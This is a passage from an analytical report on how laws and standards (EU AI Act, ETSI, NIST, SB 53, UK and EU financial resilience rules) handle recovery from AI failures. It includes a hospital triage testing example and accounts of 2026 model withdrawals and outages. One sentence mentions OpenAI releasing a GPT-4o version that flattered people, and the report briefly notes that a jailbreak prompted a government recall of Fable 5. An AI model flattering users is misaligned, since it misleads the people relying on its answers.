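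| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Developers of very large models, for the safety duties | Yes | 22 January 2026 | No, only a response |

### The EU AI Act: "as resilient as possible"

The AI Act mainly requires an outcome. Under Article 15(4), which the European Commission's *Article 15* reproduces, high-risk systems "shall be as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies". These may arise within the system or its surroundings, particularly when it interacts with people or other systems. Providers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this resilience. The Commission's summary uses "should" where the law uses "shall", but the summary has no legal force.

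The Act doesn't define "resilient", and the competing definitions lead to different duties. Under TR 24028, a provider would have to get the system working again quickly. Under NIST's first account, it might be enough for the system to degrade gracefully. The Act's phrase, resilient "regarding errors", sounds closer to withstanding errors than to recovering from them.

The article adds that providers may achieve robustness through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans". Redundancy helps much more with outages than with wrong answers, because copies of a faulty model will give the same wrong answers.

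A fail-safe plan does not have to include recovery. *Recital 75*, in the preamble to the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), describes such plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when it meets certain anomalies or leaves set boundaries. It does not cover how or when the system should restart. A credit-scoring model that detected a fault, shut itself down and stayed off for a month would fit this description.

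The Act can still reasonably be read as implying recovery. Article 15(1) requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, which is hard to reconcile with a month of downtime, and "organisational measures" could easily include a recovery plan. Articles 15(5) and 20, which cover cyberattacks and the correction of unlawful systems, also support this reading. But a provider that had a safe way to stop its system and no tested way to restart it could argue that it had complied, and Article 15(4) would not clearly contradict that argument.

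None of this applies yet. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). It moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as certain systems in employment, education and law enforcement. Systems covered by EU product safety laws have until 2 August 2028. The high-risk rules no longer apply directly to AI in machinery, but the Commission can set separate requirements for it.

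Many existing systems will have longer to comply, or may never have to. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a listed system on the market before December 2027 comes under the rules only if its provider substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. So a recruitment tool that a company launches in November 2027 and never substantially modifies could stay outside Article 15 for as long as anyone uses it. This could also give a provider a reason to choose a light patch over a thorough repair, if it feared the repair would count as a substantial modification.

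### Waiting for a robustness standard

The EU normally relies on harmonised standards to turn phrases like "as resilient as possible" into specifications. A product that meets such a standard has a presumption of conformity, so the authorities have to prove that it breaks the law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the presumption starts only when the Commission has reviewed the standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission has asked for standards in ten areas, including robustness.

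CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies that received this request, are late. In October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures to have the key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The measures include a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts.

Progress since then has been uneven:

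- The standard on quality management, EN 18286, passed its final vote in June 2026. Its catalogue entry, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), still marked it as not harmonised under the AI Act.
- The draft on cybersecurity was open for public comment from 15 May to 14 July 2026, according to CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026).
- Robustness was further behind. A July 2026 overview from Luxembourg's government, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), lists drafts on logging, transparency and human oversight, but none on robustness.

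Accuracy and robustness were originally going to share a standard. Accuracy now has its own part, which CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes as not specific to any sector, and robustness is now Part 5 of the same series. The entry for Part 5 from the German standards body, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives a planned number and a start date of 4 August 2026. That left 16 months for drafting, public comment, a vote and the Commission's review before the first high-risk duties apply. This schedule may be possible, but it would give providers very little time to build to the finished standard.

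In the meantime, the most detailed official advice on Article 15(4) comes from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA. Its *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025) is a non-binding guide that came out of a Spanish pilot scheme for testing AI under supervision. The guide is already partly out of date because it refers readers to the abandoned joint standard on accuracy and robustness, whose number now belongs to the draft on transparency. The agency plans to update the guide in light of the amendment.

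The guide treats recovery as part of the requirement. It recommends that the provider supply automatic backups of models, data and logs, ideally on a second device or service, along with ways for each of these to fail safely and tools for carrying out a plan to recover them. It also recommends keeping records of where data came from, so that staff can detect changes that affect performance. The system should be able to shut itself down if it raises an alert and nobody responds within a time that the provider has judged safe.

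The deployer has fewer duties than the provider. It should know the backup and fail-safe arrangements, train staff to use them, and report errors to the provider. If it runs the system on its own premises, it also has to follow the provider's installation and maintenance instructions exactly.

This reading goes beyond the Act's sentence, which says only that robustness "may" come from redundancy. It is also more useful than the Act because a provider could start work from it. One of its suggested measures, the number of incorrect data restores, comes close to testing whether recovery works.

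The guide's examples show how easily a discussion of resilience can narrow to redundancy. In one, police use a system that flags crime reports as possibly false. The provider runs it in several data centres, so that citizens can file a complaint at any station at any time, and tests each new version before release. This protects the police from an outage. But the guide considers it especially serious when the system labels a true complaint false, and a fault of that kind would affect every data centre at once. For these mistakes, the example relies on officers to record the correct answer, which the provider can use in later training.

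### Plans, tests and a known good state

ETSI's standard is the clearest of these texts about process. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and the difference matters in the three provisions that deal directly with recovery:

- Provision 5.2.2-5: developers and system operators shall "create, test and maintain" an incident management plan and a recovery plan for the AI system.
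- Provision 5.2.1-3: system operators shall adapt their disaster recovery plans to specific attacks on AI systems.
- Provision 5.2.1-3.1: operators should also be able to return the system to a "known good state".

An operator can therefore conform to the standard with a tested recovery plan but no trusted earlier version to return to. This is odd but defensible, because the plan might rely on switching to another supplier or having staff take over. A bigger problem is that the recommendation falls on system operators, the standard's term for organisations that embed or deploy an AI system. A bank that uses a model through another company's API does not hold the earlier versions, so it cannot restore them. The standard recommends that developers help operators cope with model changes, for example by offering versioned APIs, but it doesn't require them to keep an old version running.

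Some of its other requirements would make recovery easier. Developers and operators have to inventory their AI assets, record how these depend on one another, and control their versions. Operators have to log what the system and its users do. Anyone who intends to use a released model has to rerun its evaluations. An audit log of changes to system prompts is only recommended, which seems a mistake after Claude Code's decline in 2026, partly caused by a single line in a system prompt.

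The standard does not define an incident, a recovery or a known good state. It does not set how often an organisation must test its plan or what counts as passing, although a companion document covers how to assess conformity. Because the standard is about security, it suits an incident like a poisoned dataset better than one like a bad update. A separate provision requires systems to withstand "AI system failure" as well as attacks, but it covers how systems are designed, not how they recover.

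National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223 and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Companies don't have to follow it unless a contract or a law refers to it. It is not among the standards the Commission requested from CEN and CENELEC, so conforming to it gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

NIST's framework covers more kinds of failure in vaguer terms. Its main actions on recovery are:

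- Manage 2.3: the organisation follows procedures to "respond to and recover from a previously unknown risk".
- Manage 2.4: it has ways to replace, disengage or deactivate a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use, and people know who is responsible for doing so.
- Manage 4.1: its monitoring plans after deployment include incident response, recovery and change management.
- Manage 4.3: it follows and documents its processes for tracking, responding to and recovering from incidents and errors.
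- Govern 6.2: it has contingency processes for failures in high-risk data or AI systems from other companies.

Manage 4.3 comes closest to requiring evidence, since an organisation that follows it will have a record of each recovery. Unlike the EU texts, the framework also covers response times. Under Measure 2.6, safety metrics should reflect response times for AI system failures, so an organisation has to measure how long it takes to respond. The framework does not include a maximum response time.

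NIST presents these actions as voluntary outcomes and states that they are not a checklist. Two organisations could both report achieving Manage 2.3 even if one rehearsed a rollback every month and the other had only a paragraph in a staff handbook.

### Rules for the most advanced models

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe in a published framework how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. The law doesn't require them to describe how they would restore a model or check it afterwards. New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows the California law.

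"Responding" could include recovery, and SB 53 can make a promise to recover binding, because a developer that breaks its own published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a company's framework promised to restore a tested version within a day of any critical safety incident, California's attorney general could seek a penalty if the company missed that deadline. A company that promises nothing specific avoids this risk, which gives its lawyers a good reason to keep the wording vague.

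An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, was more concrete. It would have required developers to be able to promptly carry out a full shutdown of a model. Even this requirement concerned containment, since a shutdown stops the harm without restoring a safe service.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also concentrates on reporting. Signatories undertake to track and document serious incidents, report them with possible corrective measures, and put enough people and money into this work. A separate commitment comes closer to requiring verified recovery. If a company finds that a model's risks are no longer acceptable, it must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and reassess the risks before proceeding. This duty depends on the company's own judgement about severe risks, so an ordinary failure would not trigger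 it.

South Korea's AI Basic Act resembles the American laws in this respect. It requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computation to assess and reduce risks and to have a risk management system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, but it does not mention recovery by name.

Unlike the other laws here, China's interim measures on generative AI include a duty about availability, requiring providers to offer a safe, stable and continuous service. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through steps such as further training, and report to the authorities. The law therefore requires repair as well as a response. But the duty to repair covers only illegal content, which includes political speech the Chinese state forbids, and not wrong answers in general. Further training can also hide a fault without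 removing it, and the measures set no test for whether the fault is gone.

### How prepared governments are

Laws may have little effect if no public authority can handle an incident. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, tries to measure this capacity. The report, co-led by Zeng Yi of Renmin University of China and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, assesses 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August 2026.

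One of the indicators combines incident response, emergency coordination, system recovery and review afterwards. To score a country, researchers answered six yes-or-no questions:

1. Does an emergency plan cover AI?
2. Do government agencies have explicit arrangements for coordinating in an emergency?
3. Has the country held an exercise with an AI scenario since 2024?
4. Has it handled an actual AI incident since 2024?
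5. Are there reviews, investigation reports or improvements after incidents?
6. Are there records of a system's recovery or reactivation, or of someone verifying a correction?

The report uses the answers to place each country in one of five tiers, from S at the top to D. About 40% of the countries reached S or A, which the report calls "relatively stable arrangements". Two-thirds reached that level for identifying and monitoring risks, but only a quarter did for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Governments therefore appear better at monitoring AI risks than at dealing with the ones they find. Only five of the 24 reached the top two tiers on an indicator for controlling deployment, which includes arrangements for suspension, withdrawal and rollback.

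The 40% does not measure recovery, however. To reach tier S, a country needs an AI emergency plan, a review after an incident, either coordination between agencies or a record of recovery, and either an exercise or an actual response. A country with a plan and a review could therefore get the highest score through good coordination and one exercise, with no record of recovery. The World Internet Conference publishes results only for the whole indicator, so readers cannot tell how many countries answered yes to the sixth question.

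The method has other limits, most of which the report acknowledges. A "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence, so a secretive government with a good emergency team would score badly. General cybersecurity rules do not count unless they mention AI, although the same national team would probably handle both kinds of incident. The sample is also small, and the report does not rank countries or give them overall scores. The assessment is still useful, particularly because it separates the adoption of a rule from evidence that someone has acted on it.

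### Turning the phrase into tests: a hospital triage system

Suppose a hospital's emergency department sees 240 patients a day and up to 18 an hour at the busiest times. An AI system reads each patient's symptoms and suggests one of five levels of urgency, and a nurse confirms or changes it. With the system's help a nurse needs three minutes per patient, and without it six. The AI Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, so a new system of this kind would have to be "as resilient as possible". The provider and the hospital could turn that phrase into five requirements:

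| Requirement | Test | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| If the system stops, no patient waits more than 15 minutes for triage | Switch it off without warning at a busy hour, twice a year | Hospital |
| If it starts to rate three times as many patients too low, staff notice within two days | Mix cases with a planted fault into the normal checks | Hospital, with test cases from the provider |
| The nurse in charge can switch it off within five minutes, and it stays off | Night staff switch it off, then restart the software | Provider builds it, hospital practises |
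| A saved earlier version is running within four hours and passes a fixed set of cases | Restore it on a spare machine after every update | Provider |
| Within an hour, staff have a list of every patient the faulty version rated | Choose a past date at random and produce the list | Both |

The waiting time depends on staff, not software. One nurse can see ten patients an hour without the system, so at the busiest times the queue grows by eight patients an hour. After about 19 minutes, a new arrival waits more than 15 minutes. The hospital therefore needs a second trained nurse at the desk within 19 minutes of a failure, and the drill will show whether it has one.

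Detecting wrong ratings takes more work. In this example, the system normally rates 5% of patients too low. Each day a senior nurse re-assesses 60 patients without seeing the system's ratings, and raises an alarm if it rated seven or more of them too low. This produces a false alarm roughly once a month. If a fault raises the rate to 15%, the check has about an 82% chance of catching it on the first day and a 97% chance by the end of the second. At five minutes per patient, the check takes five hours of a senior nurse's time every day.

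The system must stay off to prevent a repeat of what happened at OpenAI on 25 July 2026, when an automated process reinstalled a configuration that engineers thought they had blocked. The fixed test set for the restored version might contain 300 past patients with life-threatening conditions. If the restored version rates none of them in the two lowest levels of urgency, the hospital can be 95% confident that it makes this mistake less than 1% of the time. Some doctors would find 1% too high and could ask for a larger set.

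The list of patients matters because switching off the faulty version does not help patients it has already rated. A two-day fault would have affected the triage of 480 patients, with about 72 rated too low instead of the usual 24. Staff would not know which 72, so they would have to check all 480, starting with those still in the waiting room and then those who had gone home.

Article 15(4) applies to the provider. The provider can't put a second nurse at the desk, but it can specify one in the instructions for use, which the Act requires deployers to follow. Providers and deployers should also keep dated results of every test, including failures, since a record of only passes would suggest that the tests were too easy.

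### Can anyone enforce "as resilient as possible"?

Critics of this kind of wording have a strong point. The phrase contains no threshold, and none of the dozen numbers in the hospital example comes from the Act. A provider whose system was down for a week can therefore reply that nothing better was possible. Engineers have no target to design to, as with "undue delay" in data protection law. Buyers cannot use the phrase to compare products, and inspectors have nothing to measure before an incident.

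The usual reply is that the Act covers systems too different for any single number, and the Spanish guide's examples support this. They include the police system that flags false reports and a system that helps a company choose which employees to promote. The promotion system could be down for a week between annual rounds without harming anyone, while 36 patients could reach the triage desk in two hours. Even two triage systems would need different limits. A rural hospital with 40 patients a day would take a day and a half to collect 60 re-assessments, so it would find it very hard to meet a rule based on the larger hospital's detection time.

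Vague wording can be enforced. European data protection law requires "appropriate" security, which is hardly more precise than the AI Act's "possible", and in 2020 the UK's data protection regulator used that law to fine British Airways £20 million after an attack exposed the data of more than 400,000 people. The regulator could point to well-known precautions that the airline had not taken, such as requiring more than a password for remote access. Authorities can argue similarly under the AI Act, because Article 8 ties its requirements to a system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, so "possible" means something like "what competent providers already do".

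There is much less agreement, though, about what competent AI providers already do to recover from incidents. A regulator could probably win against a provider that kept no earlier version of its model, but would have a harder time against a provider that kept one and never tested it. The British Airways fine also came two years after the attack, so this kind of enforcement punishes a failure and encourages other companies to prepare, but does little for the people the failure harmed.

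Harmonised standards could fill this gap or make it worse. If the robustness standard requires only a documented plan, a provider whose plan doesn't work will still have the presumption of conformity, and the authorities will have to prove that the provider broke the law. A weak standard might then protect a provider better than the bare phrase does. The drafters therefore have good reason to require test results as well as documents.

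Some fixed numbers do suit every system, so a law doesn't have to rely entirely on vague words. It could require every provider to restore a saved version at least once a year and after each major update, record how long this took and whether the restored version passed its tests, and tell customers the result. That would be reasonable for both the promotion system and the triage system, even though their acceptable recovery times would be very different. Article 15(3) of the Act already does something similar for accuracy by requiring providers to declare their system's accuracy levels in its instructions. The instructions must also state the level of robustness that the provider has tested, so a regulator could ask for recovery times there without new legislation.

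## Keeping a service running when an outside AI model fails

A bank that uses a model through another company's API has no saved version of the model to restore when it fails. The bank can switch to another model, offer a reduced service, give the work to staff, or wait. Its customers care about the service, which may recover long before the model does or stay down after the model is back.

ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* presents two industry analysts' views on how businesses should prepare. Johnny Yu of the research firm IDC says a business can keep copies of its prompts and outputs but cannot generate anything new while the supplier is down. Todd Thiemann of the research firm Omdia starts from the "minimum viable company", the systems a business must restore to operate. These can now include prompts, document collections, and the accounts and keys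 that AI agents use to log in. Yu thinks AI still mostly speeds work up and is seldom essential to it, so many firms could manage without it for a while. But a firm can become dependent without deciding to, for example by not replacing the people who used to do the work.

### Financial rules on keeping services running

Financial regulators already require firms to plan for losing a supplier, whether or not the supplier provides AI. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, sets out the UK rules, which come from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority. A firm has to:

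- identify its important business services, such as payments
- set an impact tolerance for each one, meaning the longest or most extensive disruption that is tolerable
- map the resources that each service depends on
- show that it can stay within its tolerances under severe but plausible scenarios

Suppose an insurer uses a rented model to read claims and decides that customers can bear a two-day delay in emergency payments after a flood. It has to list the model as a resource and show that it could still pay within two days if the model became unavailable in the week of a flood, when claims are highest.

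The UK rules have applied in full since 2025. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January of that year, requires financial firms to manage the risks of their information and communication technology (ICT), report incidents, test their systems and control risks from suppliers. Shelby argues that an AI system supporting a financial service clearly counts as ICT. A legal commentary on Mondaq lists the terms firms must put in supplier contracts, including business continuity, notice of incidents, moving data elsewhere, audits, subcontractors and the right to terminate. These terms are useful before a failure and for leaving a supplier in an orderly way, but they help much less during an outage. The right to take data away also does not include a right to take the model.

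### Oversight of the largest suppliers

A single firm can't do much about a supplier that hundreds of firms share. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* describes an October 2025 cloud infrastructure outage that affected many financial firms. The EU and the UK now supervise some such shared suppliers directly.

The EU's three financial supervisors, for banking, insurance and markets, published their first list of critical suppliers on 18 November 2025. They began with the registers in which financial firms record their ICT contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The 19 companies include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and IBM (Insurance Journal, *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU*, 2026). In the UK, the Treasury designated Amazon, Google, Microsoft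 and Oracle from 13 July 2026. Regulators can now gather information from the four, assess their resilience, and make and enforce rules for them, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. These powers cover only the services on which the financial system depends, and the FCA states that firms remain responsible for their own supplier risks.

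Neither list included a company that mainly builds AI models. In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, but the July designations covered only the cloud companies. Banks get some AI models through those companies, so regulators may learn something about how the models run. But overseeing a cloud company gives a regulator little influence over an AI developer's decision to change or withdraw a model.

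### The EU supervisors' statement on frontier AI

On 31 July 2026, the European Supervisory Authorities addressed the most advanced AI models in *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026). The document is mainly about attackers who use these models to find and exploit weaknesses faster than firms can repair them. It encourages firms to strengthen prevention, detection and the management of cyber risk, but hardly discusses what a bank should do when its own supplier's model stops working.

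Some of its suggestions still apply to that case. Firms should keep an inventory of their IT that includes AI components and regularly test their continuity plans for several systems failing together. They should also make sure that backups "are not exposed to the same risks as primary systems". A second model in the same data centre would not meet this condition. The supervisors describe these actions as examples, not new requirements. They have started asking the designated suppliers how they manage the new risks and expect to examine this in 2027, but no AI developer is on the first list, so those questions will mostly go to cloud and technology companies.

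### Shelby's case that AI rules leave a gap

Shelby, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, argues that regulators have built two sets of rules and that nobody has joined them. His argument has five steps:

1. Rules written for AI, such as the EU's AI Act and NIST's framework, are about the quality of a system, for instance whether it is accurate, fair, transparent and well governed.
2. Resilience rules start from the assumption that systems will fail, and are about whether the service continues.
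3. A firm can therefore have an AI system that satisfies every AI rule and still lose an important service when one supplier fails.
4. Resilience rules do not catch every AI failure either, because firms usually watch for outages and AI often fails by silent degradation.
5. Different departments look after the two sets of rules and rarely share a register, so a firm may check a model for bias without ever setting an impact tolerance for the service that uses it.

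Shelby concludes that firms should add every AI dependency to their existing resilience registers and extend their impact tolerances to cover wrong answers as well as downtime.

The first step is too sweeping. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient, and its rules on providers' quality management mention security of supply. NIST's framework goes further and calls for organisations to have contingency processes for failures in high-risk AI from other companies. A firm that followed that part of the framework would not be what Shelby calls "wholly exposed".

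The AI Act's resilience duty falls on the system's provider, not on the bank that needs the service, and it covers only high-risk uses. Credit scoring is one of these, but a customer-service assistant usually isn't, and the Act exempts systems for detecting financial fraud. NIST's framework is voluntary and does not specify how often to test a contingency process. So a firm could comply with all the binding AI law that applies to it and still have no plan for losing access to its model.

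The fourth step describes a habit of firms more than a defect in the rules. Shelby defines an impact tolerance by the "duration or extent" of disruption, so a UK firm could already set one for wrong answers. For the fifth step, he gives no figures and only infers from the separation of departments that many firms leave AI out of their registers. This is plausible, but it needs evidence more than any other part of his argument. In finance, the gap seems to lie mainly in how firms apply rules that already cover AI. The gap is wider in industries without such rules. For example, a recruitment agency that built its business on one rented model would generally have no legal duty to plan for losing it.

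### Sorting dependencies by criticality and substitutability

Shelby's method classifies each AI dependency by criticality, which is how much an important service depends on the AI, and by substitutability, which has three levels. A dependency is substitutable if the firm could switch to another model or supplier with acceptable effort and in acceptable time. It is degradable if the service could drop to a reduced or manual version within its impact tolerance, and irreducible if there is no workable alternative.

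| | Substitutable | Degradable | Irreducible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High criticality** | Tier 2: rehearse the fallback | Tier 2: rehearse the fallback | Tier 1: plan an exit, inform the board, and try to create a substitute |
| **Low criticality** | Tier 4: ordinary monitoring | Not in Shelby's list of tiers; presumably Tier 4 | Tier 3: watch that the system does not spread into critical services |

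His examples show how a dependency can change tier without any change to the AI. A firm whose assistant answers customers' first questions is in Tier 2 as long as its contact centre can take over. If the firm shrinks the contact centre to save money, the assistant moves towards Tier 1. Another firm replaces its fixed rules for monitoring transactions with a machine-learning model and then deletes the rules. It has put itself in Tier 1, perhaps without noticing.

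The tiers also help with suppliers. A firm might use one company's model for customer service, office tools and checking new customers' documents, none of which is critical on its own. If that company fails, all three stop at once, so Shelby wants firms to assess the supplier as a whole.

The method is qualitative, as Shelby acknowledges, and two people could easily put the same system in different tiers. A more serious problem is that substitutability depends on how long the disruption lasts. A contact centre may manage without its AI assistant for an afternoon, with overtime and longer queues, but not for three weeks. The same dependency would then be degradable in one scenario and irreducible in the other. In 2026, firms faced two disruptions of roughly these lengths.

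### Nineteen days without two models

On Friday 12 June 2026, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a US government export control directive that barred any foreign national from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the directive also covered foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company disabled both models for every customer that evening because it saw no other way to be sure of complying.

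In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, but disagreed that a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model available to hundreds of millions of people. Whether or not the recall was justified, customers whose products ran on Fable 5 had no notice and no fault in their own systems to fix.

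Anthropic's other models kept working, so the obvious fallback was an older Claude model. Customers who wanted a newer model from a competitor had less choice, because the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The government could therefore restrict a substitute model in a similar way.

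Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). *Fable's Return and Fallout* specifies that access returned on the API, Claude Code and other platforms that Anthropic controls. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence firm, noted that Fable 5 would now fall back to the older Opus 4.8 for some routine tasks, including coding and debugging. A customer who had tested Fable 5 on such tasks in early June therefore had to test it again in July, even though the name was the same.

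### Three suppliers down on one morning

On Thursday 3 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company (formerly xAI), all had outages. The times below are Pacific and come from the companies' status pages and news reports:

| Company | Errors began | Errors ended | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI (Grok) | About 6:30 a.m. | About 10:07 a.m. | An outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee |
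| Anthropic (Claude) | About 6:30 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | An infrastructure problem |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT and Codex) | 7:43 a.m. | 9:55 a.m. | A routing error |

The Claude outage affected the API as well as the website and coding tool, as did Grok's. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that the three suppliers had problems simultaneously for 93 minutes, from OpenAI's first errors to Claude's recovery. However, Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reported that OpenAI fixed the routing error at about 8:17 and later had another period of errors, so ChatGPT may have worked in between.

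No company has confirmed a common cause, but a link between two of the outages is plausible. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* had reported that Anthropic was leasing all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with more than 220,000 AI chips, to serve Claude's users. According to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026), SpaceXAI apologised to "impacted compute partners" without naming them. If Anthropic was one of them, a customer who kept Grok as a backup for Claude had two contracts that partly depended on the same site.

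The coding tool Cursor relies on models from more than one company but still had problems that morning, which it attributed to the trouble at Grok and Claude, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Users of Google's Gemini also reported failures, but Google confirmed only a narrower fault, which affected newly created API keys. A firm that had set up its Gemini account in advance might not have noticed this fault, but one that signed up that morning to replace a failed model would have needed one of the new keys.

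The two disruptions called for different fallbacks:

| Fallback | 12 June to 1 July | 3 September |
|---|---|---|
| An older Claude model | Available throughout | Unreliable, since several Claude models had errors |
| An OpenAI model | Older models available, the newest one restricted | ChatGPT and Codex failed; reports do not list the API |
| Trained staff | Only if they could cover 19 days | Probably enough for a few hours |

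A firm that prepared only for the June case would have kept an older model from the same supplier, the easiest substitute because it needs the fewest changes. That would have helped little in September. A model whose weights the firm held on its own machines would have kept working in both cases, but it would probably have been weaker, and the firm would have had to pay for the hardware and the people to run it.

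### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

Shelby calls a fallback "fictional" if a firm has written it down but could not use it. His test focuses on human fallbacks because firms so often cite human oversight as the answer to AI failure. A human fallback counts only if the firm has enough staff who can still do the work without the AI and who practise often enough to keep that ability. If a firm has let its manual process lapse, he treats its dependency on the AI as irreducible, regardless of what it has recorded in its register.

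A second model can also fail to provide real backup, most obviously when it shares a weakness with the first. Suppose two suppliers are each down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their failures are unrelated, both will be down together for about 13 minutes a year. If a tenth of the first supplier's downtime has a cause that also stops the second, such as a shared data centre or cloud region, they will be down together for about 4.4 hours a year, or 20 times as long. These shared causes are hard for customers to see, and they change over time. For example, a firm that checked in 2025 whether Claude and Grok shared a data centre would have missed the lease that Anthropic signed in 2026.

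A working second model may still not do the job. Shelby recommends routing all requests through a common interface, so that a firm can change supplier without rewriting its software. But instructions tuned over months for one model may get worse results from another. Suppose an insurer handles 1,500 claims a day, and its payment software expects the model's output in a fixed format. If the second model gets the format wrong in 4% of cases, staff have to enter 60 claims by hand every day. At ten minutes each, that is ten hours of unplanned work. Work in progress may not carry over either. Yu told ITPro that, as far as he knew, neither login credentials nor the state of a conversation can simply move to another model.

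The second supplier also needs spare capacity. Before Anthropic leased Colossus 1, its paying customers regularly ran into usage limits, according to Tom's Hardware. A small standby account might not be able to handle a firm's full traffic, particularly when other companies are switching to the same supplier.

Human fallbacks usually fail more slowly. People leave, new employees never learn to do the work without the AI, and the old instructions go out of date. Shelby gives no data on how quickly this happens. The speed probably depends on the task, since an experienced underwriter will probably remember how to judge a loan for years, while a team that uses unusual software twice a year may struggle by the second time.

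### Testing a fallback

Ticong suggests temporarily removing the main model from a piece of work to test whether staff can finish the same task without asking for new access, rebuilding prompts or waiting for engineers to reconnect anything. The September outages suggest that a firm should also test without its first and second choices at the same time, on a normal working day with normal traffic, because ten requests are too few to test capacity.

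Preparing for a withdrawal like June's takes a longer exercise. Few firms will work without AI for 19 days as a drill, but one could do so for a day, count the work that piled up, and calculate how long it would take to exceed its impact tolerance. If the insurer's staff could finish 900 of the 1,500 daily claims, the backlog would grow by 600 a day. If the insurer could tolerate 2,000 waiting claims, it would need another solution by the fourth day, such as temporary staff or a second model already tested on old claims.

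There seems to be no public survey of how often firms test fallbacks for AI, and the indirect evidence is thin. Yu said that organisations intending to rely deeply on AI currently have few options for keeping it running. The third Bank of England and FCA survey of AI in finance, from November 2024, found that about three quarters of firms used AI and that large general-purpose models accounted for roughly a sixth of uses. Shelby cites the survey to show how widely firms had adopted AI, but his paper contains no figure for how many could do without it.

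UK financial firms already have to show their regulators that they can stay within their impact tolerances. The regulators could therefore publish, without naming firms, how many of the firms' tests involved removing an AI model and how many firms stayed within their tolerances.

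## Resilience alongside security and safety duties

An organisation that has to recover quickly from AI failures usually also has to keep its systems secure and safe. These duties overlap, and meeting one can help with the others. In some important cases, however, resilience falls outside security or safety, or meeting one duty does not help with another.

### Is resilience part of security?

NIST calls security and resilience "related but distinct", then says that security "includes resilience". On NIST's account, a secure AI system maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability, and a resilient one returns to normal function. Returning to normal function means regaining availability and, if the system's answers had gone wrong, integrity too, so recovery seems to be one of the purposes of security.

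The argument leaves out incidents that attackers don't cause. NIST describes security as working through mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use, and the extra protocols it lists all deal with attacks. No attacker was involved when OpenAI sent out a bad configuration in July 2026, when Anthropic added a harmful line to Claude Code's system prompt, or when OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered people. The companies had to recover from their own mistakes, which a team watching for intruders would have had no reason to notice.

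Security also covers losses that nobody can recover from. If a thief copies a model's weights, the model keeps working normally, so there is nothing to restore, and a rollback cannot retrieve the copy. Security and resilience overlap in recovery from attacks, but each also covers much that the other does not.

The difference between a fault and an attack matters most in the first hour of an incident, when staff often don't know which they are dealing with. They may assume a fault and restore a backup that an attacker has altered, or take a working service offline to look for an intruder when the cause was a fault.

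### Is resilience part of safety?

NIST takes its definition of safety and its first account of resilience from the same ISO/IEC vocabulary. A safe system does not, under defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment. A system that is permanently switched off can meet this definition if nobody depends on it, but it is not resilient.

A resilient system can be dangerous. Suppose an update makes a hospital's dosing assistant recommend double doses for small children. The update also makes the software crash every few hours, and a monitoring program restarts it within 20 seconds. Under TR 24028 this looks like excellent recovery. But only the crashes interrupt the bad advice, and it resumes after each restart.

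Resilience contributes to safety when people's safety depends on the system, as patients' safety does in triage, and when the operator has checked the restored version. TR 24028 includes neither condition. NIST's first account comes closer, because it expects systems to "degrade safely". But NIST's practical approaches to safety also include the ability to shut down a system that deviates from its intended function, rather than keep it in operation.

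### Faults and attacks in the AI Act

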